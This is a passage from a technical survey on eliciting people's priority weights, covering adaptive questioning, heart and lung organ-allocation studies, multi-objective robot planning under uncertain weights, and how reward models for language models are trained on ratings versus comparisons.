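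They tested the procedure on the recorded utilities of 51 women, using some to estimate the distribution and the others to simulate answers. The model had 108 outcomes, but the procedure needed only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, or 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter threshold. With the looser threshold, the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the largest loss was 0.28. A limit on the expected loss can therefore leave a few people with poor recommendations.

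In the regret-based version, Boutilier and colleagues start with upper and lower bounds on a user's utilities and apply minimax regret. If the chosen option's largest regret is too high, they ask a question, tighten the bounds and recalculate. Their most successful strategy focuses its questions on the recommended option and the rival that gives it the most regret, which are A and B in the example. If she prefers A, the range of weights shrinks from 0.50–0.75 to 0.571–0.75, where A is always best, and if she prefers B, it shrinks to 0.50–0.571, where B is always best. One accurate answer therefore brings the largest regret to zero.

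Halving the range is less efficient because, if she says her weight is below 0.625, either job could still be the better choice. In a simulated car-rental problem with about 62 billion configurations, the strategy based on the recommended option and its rival lowered the largest regret from 18% of the best attainable value to under 2% in 80 questions. Halving the widest gaps did much worse because its questions were about cars that didn't exist.

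Boutilier and colleagues simulated users who never made mistakes, and they set aside the effects of framing. Their questions about bounds can't produce contradictions, because each one covers only what the earlier answers left open. This reduces the number of questions, but it removes the consistency check that extra pairwise comparisons provide in the AHP. A user could answer carelessly throughout and still get a recommendation with almost no calculated regret.

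Bourdache and colleagues object that people have no chance to revise their opinions when a procedure keeps shrinking the set of possible weights. Their Bayesian method never rules out a weight entirely. The person keeps comparing the current recommendation with its strongest alternative until the largest expected regret falls below a set share of its starting value. Chajewska and colleagues also use probabilities, but their update treats each answer as exactly true, so a mistaken answer can rule out the person's real utilities.

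### Forty comparisons about heart transplants

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) tried adaptive questioning with real people. Participants compared pairs of possible results of a national system for allocating donor hearts, each described by six objectives. In one pair, the second option gained 10.4 years of life per heart, compared with 9.7 for the first, and had fewer deaths on the waiting list. But it gave transplants to 57.2% of patients from disadvantaged communities, compared with 62.6% for the first. Participants could prefer either option or call the pair too close to call.

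The procedure has two phases. The cutting-plane phase starts with every possible weight vector. When a participant prefers one profile of results to another, the algorithm discards the weight vectors that clearly favor the other, which are all those on one side of a plane. For each question, it constructs two profiles that are equally good at the center of the remaining set and differ along the direction in which the weights are most uncertain, so either answer makes a cut close to the center. This phase lasts at most 30 questions and works well in practice, but it is not guaranteed to reach a given precision.

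The sieving phase provides that guarantee. It uses millions of hypothetical profiles whose squared scores sum to 1. A person's favorite among them has scores in the same proportions as their weights, so finding it reveals the weights. For example, someone with two weights of 0.6 and 0.4 likes the profile with scores of 0.83 and 0.55 best. The algorithm draws a small random sample, has the participant sort it through pairwise comparisons, and rules out other profiles that can't be the favorite. It repeats this until few remain. The cuts from the first phase eliminate many profiles before sorting begins. In simulations, sieving alone could take more than 100 questions, and the combination took fewer than either phase alone.

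The 26 people who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 quit after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers excluded them. Those who finished came from academic communities and 14 had doctorates, so their weights may not represent those of patients or the public.

To allow for noisy answers, the cutting-plane phase keeps weights that contradict an answer by only a small margin, 0.01 in the study. It treats "too close to call" as a difference within that margin. Sieving combines several answers to eliminate a profile. Their errors can add up, so the algorithm limits the total to four times the error in one comparison. The guarantee that the weights are within 0.05 of the true ones still assumes perfect answers. In simulations with errors of up to 0.1, the distance from the true weights stayed below 0.35, a much looser bound than 0.05.

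Ten further comparisons tested each participant's weights. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding "too close to call" answers. Most of these misses involved close pairs, since the second figure rises to 93.6% if misses count as correct when the predicted difference was at most 0.1. Language models that also read participants' explanations did not predict the answers better.

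Zilberstein and colleagues then averaged the weights and used data from January to March 2019 to train an allocation policy that maximizes the resulting utility. They tested the policy on the donors and patients who arrived from April to December. The table compares it with current US policy and with a policy that only maximizes predicted life years.

| Objective | Average weight | Current policy | Life years only | Optimized policy |
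|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles traveled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
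| Utility relative to hindsight optimum | – | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The hindsight optimum is the best allocation for someone who knew in advance which donors and patients would arrive. The optimized policy achieved 95% of the hindsight optimum's utility, and current policy achieved 66%. Both figures use the elicited weights to calculate utility, so they measure how well each policy serves those weights, not whether the weights are right. Most of the improvement comes from pursuing life years, since the policy that ignored the other five objectives achieved 92%.

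The case against current policy hardly depends on the exact weights. The optimized policy is worse only on distance. With the study's ranges of 17 life years and 1,000 miles, current policy could be better only if distance had more than 2.7 times the weight of life years. The participants gave it about a ninth on average. If the simulation is accurate, asking them more questions would hardly have helped to choose between these two policies, although it could still affect the design of a better one.

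### Asking about outcomes or about patients

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs organ allocation in the United States, has been replacing rigid priority tiers with points systems. It uses analytic hierarchy process (AHP) exercises to inform the weights. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (2024) reports that participants judged which of two attributes matters more for prioritizing a candidate, all else being equal.

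Zilberstein and colleagues argue that such questions confuse means with ends. To say how much distance should count in ranking patients, a person has to guess how that choice would affect survival, waiting times and fairness. Asking about results separates what people want from predictions about how to achieve it. The weights can also stay the same when the allocation rule is changed to suit new donors, patients or medical practice.

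Official figures on lung allocation show how large the differences can be. OPTN (2020) compared AHP weights from its lung committee and from nearly 200 patients, professionals and others with the weights implied by the policy of the time, which analysts had estimated from how it ranked patients. At a meeting six days later, OPTN (2020) converted the weights into rates of exchange.

| | Policy in 2020 | Committee | Community |
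|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on placement efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Weight on being under 18 | 4% | 26% | 22% |
| Days of survival after transplant worth one day on the waiting list | 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Nautical miles worth one day on the waiting list | 1.2 | 47 | 27.2 |

One committee member found the distance rates unsettling and would have answered differently if the comparisons had included numbers. Some community participants may have been thinking of long-term survival, although the score used one-year survival.

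These problems are a reason to ask more specific questions, but not necessarily questions about outcomes. Asking people to choose between two patients with stated distances and survival times would also have supplied the missing numbers, and the member suggested something similar. OPTN staff had considered a discrete choice experiment but thought such surveys work less well with patients. Comparing national statistics also seems difficult, judging by the number of people who left the heart study.

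Some priorities also concern who receives an organ, regardless of the overall results. When the lung committee discussed children, one argument was that a 50-year-old has had many more years of life than a teenager. Priority for past organ donors can be a matter of reciprocity. Outcome questions can include such concerns only if someone makes them objectives, and the heart study's six objectives included neither of these. The study also didn't test a policy based on AHP weights, so the gap between 0.66 and 0.95 doesn't show which kind of question is better.

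### When more questions stop helping

Because repetition doesn't reduce a method's bias, further answers soon add little. Suppose the biases of different methods have a standard deviation of 0.08 around the true weight, and each answer adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.06. The typical error of the average, measured as the square root of the mean squared error, is then:

| Answers | Typical error |
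|---|---|
| One answer from one method | 0.100 |
| Two answers from one method | 0.091 |
| Ten answers from one method | 0.082 |
| Unlimited answers from one method | 0.080 |
| One answer from each of two methods | 0.071 |

If two methods have independent biases, one answer from the second helps more than any number of further answers from the first. If the correlation between their biases is above about 0.44, unlimited repetition of the first method helps more, but a single answer from the second is still better than a single repetition unless the biases are identical. It therefore makes sense to combine methods that are likely to err differently, such as swing weighting and choices between whole options, instead of two methods that both ask for points.

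Adaptive questioning can hide the problem by converging quickly. Suppose the job seeker's true weight on salary is 0.50, but salary stands out when she compares whole jobs, so she chooses as if it were 0.65. When asked to choose between A and B, she picks A. The regret-based procedure narrows the range for her salary weight to 0.571–0.75 and stops with a calculated regret of zero, although A is 0.05 worse than B at her true weight. More choices of the same kind would only narrow the range around 0.65.

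In the lung exercises, the committee and the community gave placement efficiency weights of 9% and 10%, and OPTN (2022) reported that it also ranked last in an AHP exercise for kidneys. The low weight therefore wasn't peculiar to one group, but all three exercises used AHP, so their agreement can't show that the method measured the weight correctly.

### Showing people what their weights imply

When two methods give different weights, an analyst can show the respondent both results and ask which implications they accept. For the job seeker, a weight of 0.50 on salary implies that cutting an hour from her daily commute is worth $10,000 a year, while a weight of 0.75 implies about $3,300. She may find one figure absurd, or realize that she ignored the salary range when she answered. The two jobs are equally good if that hour is worth $7,500 a year, so the analyst can ask whether she would give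 up that much salary for a commute an hour shorter.

If she can reject one of the figures, the disagreement shrinks for a good reason. If both still seem acceptable after she has thought about them, she may have no precise weight, and further questions may create one instead of revealing it. It is safer to discuss the rates before showing her which job each figure favors, because she may otherwise pick the figure that supports the job she already likes.

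The lung committee tried reconciliation as a group. Members could enter their own AHP weights in a tool and see how the ranking of patients changed. Staff told them they might have to explain the strengths of views they didn't hold. The members discussed the comparisons one at a time and took informal polls. Nine favored medical urgency over survival after transplant, three favored survival and two called them equal. When they compared urgency with being under 18, thirteen of fifteen favored patients under 18. The committee planned to repeat the AHP two days later. OPTN said the aim was to agree on scenarios to model, not to reach unanimity.

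The discussion brought opinions closer together and showed that people had understood "survival" differently. But members who hear each other's arguments no longer give independent answers, and closer agreement afterwards could reflect pressure to conform. Analysts should keep the original weights so that others can see what changed and why.

### Waiting and reversible choices

Postponing a choice makes sense if the expected improvement exceeds the loss from the delay. The job seeker could gain at most 0.016 on average by waiting, and only if she learned her weight in the meantime. If she would just repeat the same questionnaire, she should choose now.

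A reversible choice lets her learn without waiting. Suppose she can try job B and later move to A with a loss of 0.01 in value, but can't leave A once she accepts it. If the trial reveals her weight quickly, she stays in B when the weight is 0.50 or 0.55 and moves to A when it is 0.62 or 0.75. Because she moves in half the cases, her expected value is 0.640 minus half of 0.01, or 0.635, compared with 0.624 for accepting A immediately. Starting with B remains better as long as the loss from switching is less than about 0.033, even though A is the better choice if both are permanent.

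Her decisions during a trial can also serve as a second method. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyze how to infer priorities from decisions made under uncertainty. If an emergency doctor treats patients for a heart attack whenever its probability exceeds 10%, the doctor is acting as if missing a heart attack were nine times as bad as treating one that isn't there. The precision of this estimate depends on how often the doctor sees cases near the threshold, because cases with an obvious answer reveal nothing about the trade-off. Halving the error takes about twice as many decisions.

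However, observed decisions have their own biases. The 81% weight on placement efficiency came from how the lung policy ranked patients, and that policy had rigid geographic boundaries. The weight reflects how the system behaved, which isn't necessarily what anyone wanted.

Postponing also leaves the existing arrangement in place, with whatever weights it implies. In January 2025, the OPTN heart committee was still preparing an analysis to help set preliminary weights (OPTN, 2025), and hospitals continued to transplant hearts under the old rules. A points system with provisional weights and a fixed review date would let the committee act before it settles every disagreement. The committee could change the weights later but couldn't reverse transplants already made under them, so it should be most cautious about weights that would sharply reduce some patients' chances.

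## How can an automated planner act on a range of weights?

Most of the choices discussed so far have been between a few options, but a robot crossing a city has to choose a direction at every junction. With two directions at each of 20 junctions, there are over a million plans, too many to list and score individually. Planning software therefore searches for the best plan under a given weight vector. If elicitation methods disagree, it has to work with a range of weight vectors instead.

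### Planning with several objectives

Planners usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process. It has states (such as the junctions on a map), actions available in each state, and probabilities for where each action leads. Each action also has a cost or reward for each objective. A policy, also called a strategy, is a rule that picks an action in every state. Adding up a policy's average costs or rewards from start to finish gives one expected total per objective, so planners can compare policies the way people compare houses or jobs.

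*Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (Chen, Boggess and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a rescue robot that should reach a victim by a short route while passing through few fire zones. Each attempt to move along a road succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is and tries again. Every attempt counts as a block traveled, so moving one block adds an average of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, blocks to the distance counted.

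Three of the robot's routes are on the Pareto frontier, which means that no other route is at least as good on both distance and risk and better on one. Route A is the shortest and riskiest. Route B has an expected distance of 6.66 and an expected risk of 1.12, which fits six blocks and one fire zone. Route C has an expected distance of 8.89 and no risk, which fits eight blocks and no fire zones.

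A policy can also choose between routes at random. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that if such policies are allowed and the objectives share the same transition probabilities, every policy on the frontier is best for some weights. Without randomization, weighted sums can miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose a fourth route had a distance of 7.8 and a risk of 0.8. Neither B nor C beats it on both objectives, but no weights make it the best route, because tossing a coin between B and C gives the same average distance and an average risk of only 0.56.

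### From intervals to bounds

Chen and colleagues treat differences between elicitation methods as uncertainty about a person's preferences. They take the lowest and highest weight on each objective, which in their example gives 0.2 to 0.7 for distance and 0.5 to 0.9 for risk. Because the weights must sum to 1 and risk gets at least 0.5, the weight on distance can only be between 0.2 and 0.5.

The planner then finds the best policy at each end of this range. Route C is best at 0.2 and route B is best at 0.5, with the switch at about 0.33. The smallest and largest totals of these two routes set the limits for any acceptable plan, which must have a distance between 6.66 and 8.89 and a risk between 0 and 1.12.

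The weights here multiply numbers of blocks and fire zones, not scores from 0 to 1. Equal weights mean that avoiding one fire zone is worth one extra block, and weights of 0.2 for distance and 0.8 for fire zones mean that it is worth four extra blocks. If the planner counted meters instead and each block were 100 meters long, B would beat C even at a distance weight of 0.2, because its weighted total would be lower (134 versus 178). A person who says that distance has 20% of the importance has probably not considered either unit. The planner should rescale the totals to match the ranges in the questions, or an analyst should ask people directly how many extra blocks they would accept to avoid one fire zone.

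With three or more objectives, giving each weight its own interval also allows combinations that no method supports. If one method gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and another gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the intervals include 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which is neither answer nor a mixture of the two.

### Permitting more than one action

Chen and colleagues compute a multi-strategy instead of a single route. It lists one or more permitted actions for each state, and a plan complies if it always takes a permitted action. A short list giving two permitted directions at each of ten junctions can represent 1,024 plans. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) had developed the idea for a single objective in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*.

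A multi-strategy is sound, in Chen and colleagues' terms, if every plan that complies with it stays within the bounds on every objective. They look for the sound multi-strategy that restricts the robot least, using a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimization problem with linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each action in each state has a variable that is 1 if the robot may take it and 0 if not. Two more variables for each state and objective track the lowest and highest expected total from that state to the end. If the robot may go west from the start, for example, the highest distance from the start must be at least

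1 + 0.9 × (highest distance from the next junction) + 0.1 × (highest distance from the start)

A large constant switches this condition off when the variable for going west is 0. The totals from the start must also stay within the bounds. Software then finds the solution that permits the most actions, breaking ties in favor of the narrowest range of totals. For the rescue map, the program has 15 on-off variables and 90 conditions, and takes less than a second to solve. The resulting multi-strategy permits only routes B and C.

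The program does not quite match the paper's definition of permissiveness, which counts forbidden actions only in states the robot can reach. Suppose one road leads straight to the goal, and another leads to a junction with three exits, two of which would break the bounds. Closing the second road forbids one action in a reachable state, while leaving it open requires forbidding two, so closing it is more permissive by the definition. The program leaves it open, because if the road were closed it would also count the junction's three exits as forbidden, even though the robot could not reach them. The program's count is more sensible, but the proof that the program matches the definition does not account for the difference.

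The method can handle fairly large problems. It solved a model of a surveillance drone with 113,901 states in 15 seconds with narrow weight intervals and 44 seconds with wide ones. But it found no solution within an hour for a model of team formation with only 12,475 states.

Widening the intervals in the drone model raised the number of states with a choice of actions from 1 to 5,996. So the robot has more freedom when less is known about the person's priorities. This is useful if the person chooses among the permitted actions, but riskier if the robot treats them all as equally good.

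### What the bounds guarantee

Chen and colleagues suggest that a robot can switch to another permitted action if its first choice becomes impossible, and still satisfy the person's preferences. The bounds don't guarantee this, because they limit each objective separately. Suppose the map had another route, D, as long as C and as risky as B. The table shows the weighted cost of each route at both ends of the range. Regret is the extra cost compared with the best route at the same weight.

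| Route | Distance | Risk | Cost at 0.2 | Cost at 0.5 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6.66 | 1.12 | 2.23 | 3.89 | 0.45 |
| C | 8.89 | 0 | 1.78 | 4.45 | 0.56 |
| D | 8.89 | 1.12 | 2.67 | 5.01 | 1.12 |

D is within both bounds but is worse than B and C at every weight in the range. If D had its own turn-off at the start, the program would include it, because that would permit more actions without breaking a bound. This problem is absent from the published map only because B and C are the only routes there that comply.

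A limit on regret would be a better test. Because a plan's largest regret occurs at a corner of the weight set, the planner can treat the weighted cost at each corner as an extra objective with its own upper bound. A regret limit of 0.6 would allow B and C and exclude D. The program would be larger, since each corner adds one variable for every state and one condition for every action in every state. For the drone model, each corner would add about 114,000 variables to the existing 576,000.

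Neither test covers changes to the map. If the fire spreads, the remaining routes may become riskier, and the planner has to calculate the totals again. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) addresses a related problem by finding multi-strategies that meet a requirement for every transition probability within given intervals. The method deals with uncertainty about the environment, not about preferences.

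### Three or more objectives

Chen and colleagues calculate the bounds from the corners of the weight set. They argue that, because of convexity, the best plans for all other weights fall within those bounds. This works for two objectives, except when plans tie at a corner. As the weight on distance rises, the best route can only become shorter and riskier, so its total distance and risk stay between their values at the two ends of the weight range.

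The argument fails with three objectives. Suppose each weight can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, which gives a set with three corners, and there are four plans:

| Plan | Costs on the three objectives | Weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | Weights 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
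| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.1, 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.62 | 0.29 |

Plans 1, 2 and 3 are each best at one corner, so the bounds are 0 to 1 on every objective. Plan 4 is clearly the best plan for weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, but it has a cost of 2 on the third objective, which is outside the bounds. The multi-strategy would therefore forbid a plan that suits some of the person's possible priorities.

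Optimization researchers face a similar problem when they try to find the worst level of each objective on the Pareto frontier. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) proves that with two objectives, the plans that are best on each objective are enough to find these levels. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) points out that this shortcut does not work with more than two objectives. According to *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021), the shortcut can then give levels that are too low or too high.

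Checking the corners is still enough to measure regret, however many objectives there are. Plan 4's regret reaches 1.42 at the third corner, twice the largest regret of the other plans. A limit on regret might therefore exclude Plan 4 as well, but with better justification, because choosing it could turn out to be a serious mistake. The remaining difficulty is computational, since the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

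### What people thought of the plans

To test their approach, Chen and colleagues asked 100 people online to weight three objectives for a robot on a grid map: a short route, low risk and collecting packages. Each person used four methods: dividing 100% among the objectives, rating each one on a scale, comparing the objectives' names in pairs, and comparing pairs of routes that were each best on one objective. For each objective, the person's interval ran from the lowest to the highest weight the four methods gave.

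On each of three maps, participants then saw a route based on their intervals and an arbitrary route that violated them. They chose the route based on their intervals 63% of the time, and rated it more accurate and more satisfying. The statistical test treats the 300 choices as independent, although each person made three. The result would still be significant with only 100 independent choices.

However, an arbitrary route is easy to beat, so the study shows that the answers contained some information about what people wanted, but not that a range from four methods works better than the weights from one. Testing that would have required participants to compare routes based on the range with routes based on a single method or on the average of all four.

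Participants also compared a single route with a multi-strategy drawn as several possible routes. They found the multi-strategy more informative 71% of the time and more satisfying 56% of the time, but they liked it better only about 51% of the time. The satisfaction result is fragile because 56% would not differ significantly from an even split with 100 independent answers.

Chen and colleagues do not report how far apart the four weight vectors were or how often they would have led to different routes, so the study doesn't show whether disagreement between the methods affected anyone's plan. Those figures would be especially useful for the two pairwise methods, because people saw only the names of the objectives in one and actual routes in the other.

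### Preparing a few policies in advance

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged their participants' weights and optimized one heart allocation policy for the average. A planner can also choose the policy whose largest regret over the range of weights is smallest, as Regan and Boutilier did in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012). For the rescue robot, that policy is B, whose largest regret is 0.45. Choosing B with probability 0.55 and C otherwise lowers the largest expected regret to 0.25.

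Keeping both routes can do better still. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes how to prepare a fixed number of policies and use the most suitable one once the uncertainty is gone. The approach starts from a finite list of possible models, which can differ in their rewards as well as their transition probabilities. Four elicitation methods would give four models with the same map but different weights. In tests on six kinds of problem, adding a second policy consistently reduced regret more than adding any later one, and in two of the six it eliminated regret.

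For the robot, B and C together also have zero regret, but only if someone finds out whether the weight on distance is above or below 0.33. Lutz and colleagues assume that the true model becomes known before the policy starts. This is realistic for blocked roads, which a rescue team can inspect, but nobody can inspect a person's weights. The person could choose between B and C, which is easier than stating exact weights, but people who choose between whole options can give too much weight to the most important objective.

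Minimizing the largest regret is hard in general, even when choosing a single policy. If only the weights differ and the policy may randomize, the single-policy problem is much easier, because it becomes an ordinary linear program.

In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) aim for a small portfolio that contains a nearly optimal policy for every weight vector, not just for a finite list. Their policies are language models that balance objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The algorithm lays a grid over the possible weights, trains models for selected grid points, and removes redundant models.

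The planner can skip most of the grid because the lowest costs at two weights limit how low the cost can be at any weight between them. In the robot example, the lowest attainable cost is 1.78 at a weight of 0.2 and 3.89 at 0.5. A straight line between these points gives 2.48 at a weight of 0.3, and the lowest cost there can't be below that. Route C costs 2.67 at 0.3, so the planner can establish that it is within 0.19 of the best possible cost without solving the problem again.

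With four objectives, the grid contained 14,911 weight vectors, but the algorithm trained only 11 or 12 models and kept 5. Spacing the weights evenly can produce redundant models. In one test, about whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a model with equal weights on two objectives gave almost the same response as a model with all the weight on one of them. The algorithm instead chose weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, which gave a clearly different response. A portfolio like this lets people compare how the models behave before they commit to any weights.

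### Policies that take weights as an input

Another approach is to train one policy that takes the weights as an input and adjusts its behavior to them. Training it on each objective alone would not be enough, because the best policy for balanced weights may not be the best for any single objective.

*Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026) shows that a single dataset is enough to find a nearly optimal policy for every weight vector, including vectors that people choose after seeing the results. The data must come from a simulator, and the rewards for each objective must be known. The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of objectives. Going from 2 to 20 objectives raises the factor that depends on the number of objectives from about 1.7 to 4, and this factor never exceeds the number of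 states.

A trained policy may not respond to the weights as intended. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained agents to play three games and tested them with 30 weight vectors (*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, 2026). They used a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, to measure whether raising the weight on an objective also raised its reward.

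| Game | First objective | Second objective | Third objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Multiplayer battle game | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Snake | −0.16 | −0.66 | 0.96 |

In Snake, raising the weight on the second objective tended to lower the reward for that objective. The researchers suggest that the design of the rewards, the training or the game itself may be the cause. Standard measures of performance did not reveal the problem. In two of the games, an agent that received no weights scored higher on the most common measure, which is based on how good the outcomes are across the frontier, regardless of whether they match the weights.

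Performance also depends on which weights the policy is trained on. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) write the weights into a language model's prompt, for example as "80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, an adversary keeps shifting the distribution towards the weights on which the model currently does worst. None of the three fixed distributions they tried worked well for both pairs of goals they tested. The one concentrated on balanced weights was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humor and helpfulness. The adversarial version matched or beat all three on both pairs. It took 9 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with 102 hours for 11 separate models.

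The adversary looks for weights that give a low weighted reward, rather than a high regret. But a reward can be low because no model could do well under those weights, and extra training on them then achieves little. Training against regret would avoid this, but the researchers would first need to estimate the best attainable reward for each weight vector.

A policy that takes weights as input needs a single weight vector each time it acts. Someone whose answers give a weight between 0.2 and 0.5 can run the policy at several points in that range and compare the outcomes. If the outcomes are all the same, the disagreement between the answers may not matter for this decision, or the policy may be ignoring the weights. Trying much more extreme weights can help distinguish these explanations.

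## What happens when AI models are trained on people's ratings or comparisons?

Someone has to supply the weights for a policy that takes them as an input, but developers of AI assistants usually skip that step. They show people responses from a language model, ask how good each response is or which of two is better, and train the model to write the kind of response people favored. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. The trained model ends up trading accuracy against brevity, even though nobody had to say how much one matters compared with the other.

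### How a reward model turns answers into scores

People can't judge every response a model writes during training, so developers first train a neural network, called a reward model, to stand in for them. It reads a request and a response and outputs a single score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard way to fit a reward model to pairwise choices, the Bradley–Terry model. This uses the logit formula from choice experiments, but the network scores each response as a whole instead of adding up scores for listed objectives. Software adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores affects these probabilities, so adding 5 to both scores leaves them unchanged. When people give ratings instead, the network learns to predict the rating, usually by minimizing the squared error.

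Neither kind of reward model contains a stated weight for accuracy or length. Suppose response a is long and has a small error, while response b is short and correct. If 60% of people choose a, the reward model has to score it higher, which implies that the extra length outweighs the error. Nobody stated that judgment, and some of the people who chose a may not have noticed the error. If accurate responses in the data also tend to be long, the choices may not show whether people were rewarding accuracy or length.

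Researchers can estimate the implied weights afterwards by measuring features of the responses and checking which features people favored, but the results depend on the dataset. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three datasets and found that people favored polite responses in two of them but not in the third, which came from an online arena for comparing models.

### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

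An early test came from Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*. They collected ratings of single responses on a scale from 1 to 7, and comparisons of pairs in which people could also call a tie. Then they checked whether the response with the higher rating also won the comparison. The two methods gave different results for about 60% of pairs, both for people and for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. The human figure comes from 500 pairs:

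| Ratings and comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Favor the same response | 27.3% |
| Both give a tie | 13.3% |
| Only one gives a tie | 45.0% |
| Favor opposite responses | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from ties. A seven-point scale produces many ties because two responses can both deserve a 6 even if one is slightly better. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same response about two-thirds of the time.

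The ratings and comparisons also came from different people, thirteen for each task, so the 60% mixes differences between methods with differences between people. In the same study, Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority view of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table above in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1%. Ratings therefore agreed with comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons agreed with other people's. The method may still have had some effect, because the table combines several people's answers on each side, which should have reduced the noise and raised agreement. But 60% is far too high an estimate of that effect.

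Even when everyone answers the same question, much of the disagreement is about whether two answers are tied. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a preference. People also change their own answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons in a second session, and people favored the same response 68% of the time. This was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

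Two later studies had the same people use both methods. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked annotators to rate two responses and then say which was better and by how much. The difference in ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. Yet in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, annotators consistently preferred one response. The correlation was high partly because annotators had just given their ratings when they made the comparison, and because the researchers had discarded outlying answers.

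In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four versions of a language model side by side, then ranked and rated them. The version with the highest rating also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. Ratings showed a small difference between the two best versions that rankings did not. In the HelpSteer2 data, by contrast, comparisons were more sensitive to small differences than ratings were. The reason may be that *PRISM-X* used a rating scale from 0 to 100, which leaves more room for small differences than HelpSteer2's five-point scale.

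A rating or comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that someone sees a clear difference between two responses, but poor evidence about a close pair. A tie on a coarse scale doesn't show that the person is indifferent.

### Testing a model with the question that trained it

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. They used feedback from GPT-3.5 for both because they had too little human data. For each of 553 new instructions, a small language model wrote 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then compared the selected responses with those from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points this selection added to the small model's win rate.

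| How people judged | Reward model trained on comparisons | Reward model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 5.3 |
| Ratings | 4.3 | 5.0 |

Each reward model looks better when people judge it with the kind of question it was trained on. But the 0.7-point advantage in the second row is well within sampling error, which is about 2 points for a win rate from 553 instructions. The experiment does show that the large benefit of training on comparisons mostly disappeared when people judged with ratings.

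One explanation is that each question draws people's attention to different qualities, so a reward model trained on the answers learns to favor the qualities people will favor when asked the same question again. It isn't clear which qualities these were, because the paper's abstract says people gave denser responses higher ratings, but in its worked example the people making comparisons preferred the denser response and the people giving ratings marked it down. Whichever qualities they were, developers who train and test with the same question can't detect a bias in that question, so success on such a test is weak evidence that a model serves people's values.

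The choice between ratings and comparisons seems to matter less when the data is otherwise the same. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and comparisons of the same responses, then tested how often each model preferred the better of two responses in a standard benchmark. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0%, compared with 91.5% for plain comparisons and 92.7% for comparisons that gave strong preferences more weight. Training on ratings first and then on these weighted comparisons gave 93.7%. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the same data with many other language models and found a larger advantage for ratings, but the gap was much smaller for the stronger models.

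### What people say they want and what they reward

Unlike these studies, PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, asked people about their priorities. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how important seven qualities of AI responses were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then held several conversations, in each of which up to four models answered their first message and they rated every answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used 29,347 of these ratings, from 1,396 people and 21 models, to compare people's stated priorities with the qualities they rewarded in their ratings.

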